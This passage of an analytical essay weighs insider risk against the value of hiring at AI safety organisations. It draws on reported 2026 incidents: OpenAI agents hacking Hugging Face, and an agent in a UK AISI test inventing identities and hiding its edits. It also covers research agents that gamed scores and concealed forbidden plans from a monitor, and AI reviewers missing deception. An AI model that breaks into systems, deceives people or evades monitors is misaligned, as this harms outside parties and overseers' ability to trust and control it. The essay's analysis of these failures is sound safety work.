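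OpenAI had already seen several warning signs. In its incident report, published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledges that an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service had crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

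OpenAI's monitoring did raise the alarm, so the failure was mostly in triage. According to the company, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communications. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is blunter, describing signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

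Attribution then depended on Hugging Face, which announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data. On 19 July another internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its evaluations again, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation and that OpenAI's systems appeared in its records, which let the companies make the match faster than either could have alone.

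Even at OpenAI, many research jobs shared one credential for the internal service. The company removed it from new jobs after the July crash. A nonprofit could make the same change in an afternoon, and would then have a much better chance of telling one person's work from another's.

OpenAI also had trouble finding everything it needed to stop. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving the family of research models mainly responsible was shut down. On 29 July the company found and shut down one more version of the model, which had little traffic. A developer that can overlook a copy of a model it is urgently trying to contain could also overlook one that nobody has reported.

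### Two reports and a much larger search

People first believed that one or two OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the number was roughly 700, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Two reports on 26 August gave a fuller account. OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the independent analysis by METR and Redwood Research was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

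Greenblatt and two METR employees spent six days at OpenAI. They interviewed nine researchers in some depth and reviewed about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought, many of them millions of words long or close to it. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records. When they pointed out how incomplete these were, the company invited them back and provided almost 1,200, some of which were also in the first set. METR estimates that the final collection covers a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board during the attack.

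METR could not search OpenAI's infrastructure directly or question the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI also set the scope, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation. METR therefore did not assess the decisions to let the evaluations continue, the part of the incident most relevant to detecting misconduct by staff. One commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that OpenAI should not take credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. They wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes, and suggested that the law should require it after serious incidents.

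The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now also wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, and ideally to remove parts of the data and see whether the behaviour changes. These requests are about the causes of an AI's behaviour. Someone investigating human misconduct would have more use for approval records and access logs, neither of which appears to have been part of METR's work at OpenAI.

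OpenAI's own search for other incidents has been much larger. It covers about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records and costs more than US$500,000 a day, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). The company expected the work to take months, and three months at that rate would cost about $45 million. It still considered Hugging Face the most severe case it had found, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of activity by its agents, as Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. A notice does not necessarily mean that an agent stole anything.

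OpenAI had kept enough records to search back several months, which many organisations could not do, and it was willing to pay for the search. But it needed the search because it had not known what its agents were doing at the time.

The security firm Asymmetric Security analysed the Medicare intrusion described below and related activity. Information Age's *OpenAI researchers fired after sharing ‘sensitive’ safety data* (2026) reports that the firm could not rule out access to sensitive information, because some data on outside services had expired after 48 hours, before anyone looked for it.

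### Months between event and discovery

Other incidents took longer to discover than Hugging Face. The dates below are the closest that the public record allows.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | About a week |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August | 6 to 11 weeks |
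| OpenAI agents enter a New South Wales government website | June | 29 September | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic models breach outside organisations during evaluations | From April | By 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed it | Up to 4 months |
| Google model breaches outside systems | May | By September, when Google confirmed it | Up to 5 months |

The last two delays are upper limits, because a company may know about an incident before it confirms it publicly. Anthropic's discovery was probably recent, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly slows research after its own models secretly coordinated hacks* reports that Anthropic found the breaches during the kind of review that OpenAI's incident had prompted across the industry. Without that incident, Anthropic might have taken longer to find them.

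Outsiders also found activity that OpenAI had not made public. A group led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German software wiki that had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reports that the posts appeared under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", and that 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service. Neither fact proves who was responsible, since anyone can choose a username and Microsoft has many customers. OpenAI now calls the episode the "wiki incident", which is stronger evidence of who was responsible than the usernames are.

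Slow detection matters even if an organisation eventually finds every case. Suppose that staff in the earlier 100-person organisation run one unsanctioned experiment a year, and that each takes three months to discover. On an average day, there is about a 22% chance that at least one remains undiscovered. Until an experiment is discovered, a thief could copy the model or a colleague could use it without knowing what it was trained to do. Having no known cases from recent months is also weaker evidence than having none from older months, because recent cases may not have surfaced yet.

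### From agents to people

These delays matter for human misconduct because organisations would have to rely on the same logs, alerts and responders to catch it. A researcher's unsanctioned experiment would usually run on the same cluster as approved work, and an AI agent might carry it out for her. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were much easier to notice than the weekend experiment, because they crashed an internal service, set off alarms and damaged a company that complained in public.

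However, the inference is imperfect because the cases differ in several ways. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning mainly in internal coding and less in research runs, where the agents operated. Some staff work in areas it watches more closely. Employees also have managers who ask what they are doing, colleagues who sit nearby and careers to lose. Finally, using the wrong model differs from breaking into another company's servers, because a list of approvals can reveal it without any analysis of behaviour.

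The sample is also biased, though the direction is unclear. Incidents that nobody has found are missing from the table, and some may already be older than the ones in it. But a company that searches months of old records will find old incidents, so the delays may overstate how long it would take to notice something today. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but nobody outside the company appears to have checked this.

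Detection times vary even more in cases involving people, from about two days for the recorder at OpenAI to 19 months for Linwei Ding's first upload at Google. With so few cases of either kind, we cannot use the agent incidents to estimate a detection rate for unsanctioned experiments, but they are a reason not to assume that a large budget makes the rate high. An organisation that estimates its own rate at 80% should be able to explain why it would do so much better than these developers did.

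### Warnings from staff

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (29 September 2026) reports that two employees emailed senior executives months before the agents' attacks, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. In the longer text that DT Next reprints under the same title, executives reply that the tests have to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models can be released on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed.

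The newspaper saw the messages, so the employees almost certainly raised the subject, but it is less clear how specific their warnings were. A general complaint about monitoring would have been easier to dismiss than a description of what the agents might do, and executives at a large company probably receive many warnings about problems that never occur. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them, but recognises a need to move faster. Outside security researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had initially disregarded their reports too, so the problem may not have been limited to two emails.

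In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan warn organisations not to assume that serious insider problems happen only elsewhere, or that someone will read the warning signs correctly. One of their cases is Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Colleagues had noticed alarming behaviour, but when he moved, the army kept its detailed notes on him locally and passed on only brief, favourable evaluations. His supervisors had a reason not to write bad ones because the army was short of psychiatrists.

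OpenAI lost track of its warning signs in a similar way, although the crime has nothing in common with a hazardous experiment. One team saw the agents' activity in May, different responders dealt with the alerts in June and July, and two employees had written to executives. Anyone who had put these observations together would have had a much stronger reason to stop the evaluations. The people who could stop them also had a release date to meet. In a nonprofit, the equivalent might be a director who has heard two odd remarks about a researcher and needs her paper to renew a grant.

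Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because disasters followed the warnings, so their guide cannot show how often similar warnings turn out to be harmless. An organisation that investigated every odd remark would waste time and upset its staff. An organisation could instead keep one confidential list of concerns, make one person responsible for reading it, and look more closely when several concerns involve the same project.

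OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. This means someone has to justify continuing, whereas previously someone had to justify stopping the evaluation. A nonprofit can adopt the same default at almost no cost by agreeing to pause any unexplained job until its owner explains it. Charnock and colleagues also propose that embedded assessors check whether staff escalate and review alerts properly, which would test the part of the process that failed in June.

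### Agents and the limits of review

AI agents can use up an organisation's review capacity even if it hires nobody. In the earlier model, 20 people each run 20 experiments a year, and two reviewers have time to examine all 400. Now suppose that agents allow each person to run 200. The total rises to 4,000, the reviewers can examine only a tenth, and the detection rate falls from 80% to 8%. The expected number of undetected unsanctioned experiments rises from 0.04 to 0.18 a year:

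20 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.184

This calculation assumes that each person has a 1% chance of running one unsanctioned experiment in a year, however many experiments they run. That may be too optimistic, because every new run is another opportunity to exceed an approval. If the risk instead rises in proportion to the number of experiments, an organisation of 20 running ten times as many would have two unsanctioned experiments a year, of which about 1.84 would go undetected. That is more than twice the 0.84 that went undetected in the original model's organisation of 100.

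Anthropic has reported running about 30,000 agents at once. No developer could have people read everything that so many agents do. Even checking each agent for five minutes a day would take 2,500 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 300 people. Most of these agents are probably writing code or doing other routine tasks, and many may work on the same project, so there are probably fewer experiments than agents.

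An AI could screen all 4,000 experiments and pass the suspicious ones to the two human reviewers. The benefit depends on how many unsanctioned experiments it flags and how many harmless ones it flags by mistake. In the table, the reviewers can still examine 400 experiments between them and are assumed to recognise eight in ten of the unsanctioned ones they examine.

| How the organisation chooses experiments for human review | Detection rate | Expected undetected per year |
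|---|---|---|
| At random | 8% | 0.18 |
| AI flags 80% of unsanctioned experiments and 30% of others | 21% | 0.16 |
| AI flags 50% of unsanctioned experiments and 10% of others | 40% | 0.12 |
| AI flags 80% of unsanctioned experiments and 10% of others | 64% | 0.07 |

False alarms matter as much as missed cases. If the AI flags 30% of harmless experiments, the reviewers have time to check only a third of its 1,200 flags, and most of the benefit disappears. Even in the best case in the table, they would examine about 2,500 harmless experiments for every unsanctioned one the AI flagged. People are bad at spotting things they almost never see, so the reviewers' accuracy would probably fall below eight in ten.

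METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the best public test of AI reviewers on this kind of material. METR used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and could not have finished in the time available without them. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but one missed a large amount of data and another invented differences between two sets of records. The reviewing agents also tended to accept the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. In one case, the reviewer's summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR thinks a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

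The reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack. METR did not catch it lying, but could not rule out that it had given a misleading picture. A safety organisation that uses the same model for research and review runs a similar risk, so it would be sensible to use a model from another developer for review.

A small organisation would also struggle to afford this. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits, or roughly $300 per record reviewed. At that price, screening 4,000 experiments a year would cost $1.2 million. However, most experiments would leave much shorter records, and a simple check would cost far less than reconstructing an attack by hundreds of agents. The simplest check, whether a job used the model named in its approval, can be done through compute accounting without AI.

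An AI reviewer would be more useful for harder questions, such as whether a researcher's changes to her method still fall within what the committee approved. These questions require judgement, where METR found its agents weakest. A nonprofit could have people check a random sample of the experiments that the AI had cleared, but with one unsanctioned experiment every five years, the sample would almost never contain one. The nonprofit would learn more by using the dummy cases suggested earlier, because it could see within weeks how many the AI misses.

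## Whether more safety research is worth the added risk

Whether to hire depends on how many unsanctioned experiments the organisation misses, the value of another researcher's work (V), and the average harm of one undetected experiment (H). If V is one researcher-year of safety work, then with the illustrative figures from earlier, a hire is worthwhile when H is below 500 researcher-years if reviewers have time to spare, and below 100 if they do not. Nobody has measured V or H, but there is some evidence about what raises or lowers each.

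### Comparing a year of research with a catastrophe

Researcher-years make more sense as a unit of harm if the value of a year of research (V) and the harm from an undetected experiment (H) are both changes in the probability of the same catastrophe. A year of research lowers that probability slightly and an undetected experiment may raise it, so the size of the catastrophe, which might kill millions of people, cancels out.

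Suppose that 600 safety researchers working for ten years would together make an AI catastrophe one percentage point less likely. Each of their 6,000 researcher-years then lowers the probability by about one in 600,000, so a harm of 100 researcher-years is equivalent to a one in 6,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, and a harm of 500 to a one in 1,200 chance. An organisation whose reviewers are fully occupied should therefore hire only if the average undetected experiment has less than a one in 6,000 chance of ending in catastrophe. This limit would be one in 600 if safety research were ten times as effective, or one in 60,000 if it were a tenth as effective.

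No organisation could check such a figure against experience. By the earlier calculation for clean records, ruling out a chance above one in 6,000 would take about 18,000 undetected experiments without a catastrophe. If 600 researchers each had a 1% chance of running an unsanctioned experiment in a year, that would take 3,000 years. An organisation has to estimate H instead by asking how a particular experiment could lead to disaster, including whether the model is capable enough to do great harm and whether anything would stop it from spreading. H is close to zero for most experiments on small models.

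Some people would reject the trade even with favourable numbers, because on many moral views causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one, and the people who would suffer from a reckless experiment never agreed to it. An organisation is also likely to underestimate H, because it gets the credit for its research while outsiders would bear most of the harm. But refusing to hire also carries risk, since it leaves in place whatever danger the research would have reduced. A reasonable compromise is to forbid the few experiments that could plausibly cause a catastrophe by themselves, unless the organisation can contain them, and to use the hiring rule for the rest.

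### A field short of supervisors

The value of another researcher depends partly on how many there are already. *ai safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time staff, up from the same analyst's count of about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, about 600 do technical research and 500 do other work such as policy. Technical staff numbers have grown by about 21% a year since 2010, but one commenter estimates that the number of people making AI more capable is growing by 30–40% a year. If technical safety staff kept growing by 21% a year and capability researchers by 35%, the number of capability researchers per technical safety researcher would double in a little over six years.

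These totals depend heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. The analysis gives a combined total of 85 technical safety staff for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports a much higher estimate by Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm that searched online profiles and other public sources in early 2026. The firm found 373 safety staff at those three companies and xAI, or about 3% of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low but declined to provide their own figures.

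Counts of staff at safety organisations also miss many academics who work on safety. A language model classified 8.3% of the papers accepted at two of the main machine-learning conferences in 2026 as safety papers, compared with 0.3% at three conferences in 2019. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. One more hire at a safety organisation therefore adds proportionally less to the world's safety research than the staff counts suggest.

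Employers say they lack experienced people more than they lack applicants. MATS Research, which trains new safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of people before the mentoring gets worse, and an organisation that grows too quickly can overwhelm the seniors it has. MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, and it has an interest in the demand for training. However, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on the subject, also found a strong supply of juniors and a shortage of people to mentor them.

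A shortage of supervisors limits how many people an organisation can safely hire, as well as how much research it can produce, because the people who can mentor a junior are usually the only ones who can tell whether an experiment has gone beyond its approval. Suppose mentoring a junior takes four hours a week, or 184 hours over a 46-week year, and reviewing the junior's 20 experiments takes eight hours each, or another 160 hours. A senior who spent 1,600 hours a year on nothing else could mentor and review four juniors. A manager who counted only the mentoring time would put the limit at eight, and would hire twice as many juniors as the organisation could check.

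Hiring more juniors than that worsens both sides of the hiring rule. If a junior without proper supervision produces half as much useful research, V falls to half a researcher-year, and H must be below 50 rather than 100 for the hire to be worthwhile.

Scarce supervision has also changed how organisations recruit. The employers MATS interviewed gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to an endorsement from a trusted colleague. This could help with screening, because a former supervisor may know how someone reacts to being told no. However, several found that a three-month fellowship was too short to tell whether a researcher was truly independent or did well only under close supervision. Relying on personal endorsements also favours people who already think alike, a weakness of small groups.

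### Safety research that makes AI more capable

V can also be smaller than it looks, or negative, if safety research speeds up the development of dangerous AI. The best-known dispute about this concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano and others published an influential version in 2017, partly as a step towards making AI do what people want.

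The method also made models much more useful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, which it released later that year. Critics argue that the research turned an awkward text predictor into a product, attracted heavy investment and left less time to solve harder safety problems. Christiano replied in 2023 that developers would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. He also thought that delay would have led people to underestimate what the models could do, and that change would have been more abrupt once they found out. In addition, he thought that more ambitious safety methods needed to build on this one.

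Nobody can observe what would have happened without the method, so the dispute is unlikely to be settled. It matters for hiring because the harm the critics describe came from open, approved and published research. Reviewers who looked only for unsanctioned experiments would have found nothing wrong with it.

A related worry is that some safety research only produces gains that more capable models would have brought anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested this on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure progress. They scored 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and extracted a single factor that explained about 71% of the variance between models. They then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that factor.

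MT-Bench, a test of whether people would like a model's answers, had a correlation of 0.79 with general capability. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, had a correlation of 0.62. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68, so these supposed measures of alignment behaved much like measures of capability. A company could train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues recommended that designers of safety benchmarks report their benchmarks' correlation with general capability.

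The study shows that capable models score well on some safety tests, not that safety research makes models more capable. This is a reason to doubt V where a team's only evidence of success is such a test. The models it covered, such as Llama 3, are also old now. Researchers have since tried to measure safety separately from capability. In 2025 a group that included Ren released MASK, which compares a model's statements under pressure with its apparent beliefs, so that greater knowledge alone cannot earn a good score. In the group's tests, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. An organisation can use tests like this to check whether a candidate's past work improved safety at a fixed level of capability.

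### The case against safety jobs at developers

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the leading developers, thinks that safety-minded people should be very reluctant to work for them. He made this argument in a complaint to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit whose job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. Some of these jobs, such as IT support and product management, had little to do with safety. He argues that people in the real safety jobs cannot keep up with how fast companies build larger models, so their role is close to ceremonial. He adds that a company can point to its safety team to avoid stricter rules or attract other idealistic engineers.

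If Ellen is right, V is negative for many jobs at developers, and those jobs would not be justified even if there were no insider risk. He makes exceptions for staff who can narrow a system's purpose, as makers of other machines do when they design for safety, and for staff willing to expose bad practice.

One participant in the same discussion replied that even a ceremonial post has uses. Its holder learns what the company is doing, discusses the dangers with colleagues who might otherwise never hear about them, and is already there if the company's politics change. An insider can also leave a record of internal warnings, which an outsider cannot. Ellen answered that this would persuade him if staff blew the whistle, but he doubted they would.

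Wiblin is more optimistic in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He says that pressure from objecting staff, journalists and advocates has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He argues that companies respond because many people inside them want to do the right thing, and because managers fear that staff will decide they are working for the bad guys. Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, the organisation Ellen criticised, so he is not a neutral judge of its advice.

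The two positions are closer than they seem, because staff who will never leave or speak publicly give a company little reason to listen. The record from 2026 is mixed. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring said that no new measures followed, but METR could find flaws in Anthropic's monitoring only because it had inside access. Ellen's argument therefore seems strongest against jobs that mainly help to build or sell models, and weaker against jobs that let people stop or report something. It also applies to nonprofits that train researchers whom developers later hire, since some of the value of that training goes to companies whose work may increase the danger.

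### Approved tests that reached real people

The hiring rule so far counts only harm from unapproved experiments. But in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had a serious incident during a test that its staff were allowed to run.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. The models had internet access and ran without their developers' cyber safeguards, as was usual in the institute's cyber tests. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute had authorised the test, and no member of staff had broken a rule.

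In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused its accounts. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called the Mythos sequence its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instruction.

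The behaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

Allowing internet access had seemed acceptable with earlier models, and the institute did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. An approval can therefore go out of date even when nobody changes the experiment. A safety organisation could prevent this by making every approval expire when researchers switch to a more capable model. The institute also found that, in some runs, a misconfigured prompt had led agents to treat the task as unsolvable within its limits. The prompt was only part of the cause, because some agents broke the limits even with correct instructions.

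Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that is not a general accident rate. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, under conditions chosen to bring out a model's full abilities. Even a much lower rate would change the hiring rule, though. Suppose a new researcher carries out four hazardous experiments a year, all approved, and one in 100 goes wrong. That is 0.04 accidents a year, four times the 0.01 unsanctioned experiments expected from the same person. If an accident does as much harm on average as an undetected unsanctioned experiment, the hire is worth making only when:

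V > 0.01H + 0.04H = 0.05H

With V at one researcher-year, H must be below 20 instead of 100, or below about 24 instead of 500 if reviewers have time to spare. Spare review capacity raises the limit so little here because checking afterwards whether someone had permission doesn't prevent an approved test from going wrong. Better containment would help more, and the institute is now adding finer controls on what its agents can reach online.

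The institute also learned something important from the incident, which should be weighed against the added risk. It exists to discover what models can do before the public gets them, and it published its findings. But it could have learned much of this on a simulated internet, without involving a maintainer who had not agreed to take part.

### Hiring first into work that needs no hazardous access

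The unsanctioned experiments and accidents that matter most require access to something dangerous. An organisation can therefore hire first for jobs that do not need such access, and add hazardous ones only when it has people to supervise them.

| Tier | Examples of work | Access | What limits hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Management, policy, theory, research on small open models | No strong unreleased models or hazardous findings | Budget and ordinary management time |
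| Middle | Running approved tests on strong models | Queries and results, with safeguards on | Time to classify and approve requests |
| High | Training models to deceive, testing with safeguards off | Fine-tuning, disabled safeguards or weights | Time to approve, contain and review every experiment |

There seems to be plenty to do in the low tier, judging by the posts that employers find hardest to fill. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of people who run leading organisations in the field. They struggled most to find good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. None of these descriptions implies that the person hired would need to fine-tune a strong model.

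Some low-tier hires would also make the high tier safer. If a chief of staff took over enough administration to free a fifth of four senior researchers' time, the organisation would gain 0.8 of a working year from people who understand the experiments. If they reviewed one experiment a day, they could cover 160 more a year, which is as many as eight researchers run.

Much technical research fits in the low tier too. Of 2,328 safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences between 2019 and 2026, 657 were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which researchers can often do on small open models. Only five were on model organisms like the one in the weekend experiment. Much safety work does not appear at these conferences, including many reports by developers and nonprofits, so the true share of hazardous research is probably higher.

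In the earlier 100-person organisation, 20 specialists could run all 400 hazardous experiments, the most that the two reviewers can examine. The other 80 staff would need no hazardous access. A tenth of a reviewer's time would have to be available before each new specialist started, so the organisation could add high-tier posts only as fast as it added reviewers.

This arrangement has drawbacks. Ambitious researchers may leave if they have to wait years for the most interesting work, and managers may promote them early to keep them. The specialists would also be the staff best able to hide something. Low-tier staff could still experiment on private machines, though without the organisation's strongest models and hazardous findings. Tiers would be least useful to an organisation that exists to test the most dangerous systems, because most of its valuable work is in the high tier.

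### Replacing some hires with AI researchers

An organisation can record everything an AI agent does on its systems, and the agent has no personal laptop and cannot take a job with a rival. If agents could do some of the work, a safety organisation might do more research without giving more people access to hazardous material.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 could fix ten known faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Their study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, was carried out mainly at Anthropic.

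Four agents first surveyed the literature on a fault. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each agent proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the outcome. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

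(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A method that achieved 60% on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, rather than the ordinary average of 40%, so agents could not succeed by ignoring a benchmark. The evaluator also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematical ability or ability to follow instructions. It did not reject methods that made the model more capable, so the study did not test for capability spillover.

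For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the faults were far from fully corrected. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the full system achieved 23% to 29% of the possible improvement.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours for each. They collected 30 ideas covering seven faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, since the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But running five agents for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, cost only $960 in model use, not counting the processors, while one person's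 eight hours cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

In a harder trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had raised the early version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

The most useful result for a safety organisation may be that removing the agents' internet access caused no detectable loss of performance in a test on sycophancy. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the evidence is thin. If the result holds up, an organisation could run this kind of research offline and close the route through which UK AISI's agents reached real people.

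The agents also broke rules. A monitor that read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, led to 39 confirmed cases of cheating, or 2.4% of methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would not recognise it. No cheating method became a reported result. But the monitor may have missed some cases, and if it missed half, the true rate was nearly 5%. The agents and their reviewers were also based on the same model, a weakness that METR's Hugging Face investigation shared.

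People could not have checked all 1,601 methods themselves, because at a day each the review would take one person eight years. The study could rely on automatic checks because it chose faults with measurable outcomes, but much of safety research has no such outcomes.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI explain why the remaining work is harder to hand over to AI. Someone has to judge whether a good test score means that a powerful model is safe in the world, and how much evidence several studies provide together when they share assumptions. People are unreliable at these judgements, so training an AI to satisfy human judges can produce research that looks right but is wrong in ways reviewers tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, and many copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues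 argue that these errors could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

Their argument is partly a forecast, since they accept that people can still catch many of today's errors fairly easily. It also applies to research done by humans, though they expect errors in research done by AI to be harder to find. But it suggests that, for a short-staffed organisation, agents will replace the wrong people. Agents are good at trying many variations on a measurable problem, which juniors often do now, but they create more work for senior researchers, who are already scarce.

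The employers MATS interviewed have noticed something similar in software, where experienced engineers spot and correct badly designed AI code that juniors often accept. The employers expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. If they stop hiring juniors, they will reduce insider risk for now but train fewer people who could later supervise staff and agents. A safety organisation could therefore keep some junior posts and have those juniors check the agents' work on low-hazard models, with a senior researcher reviewing a sample of their decisions.
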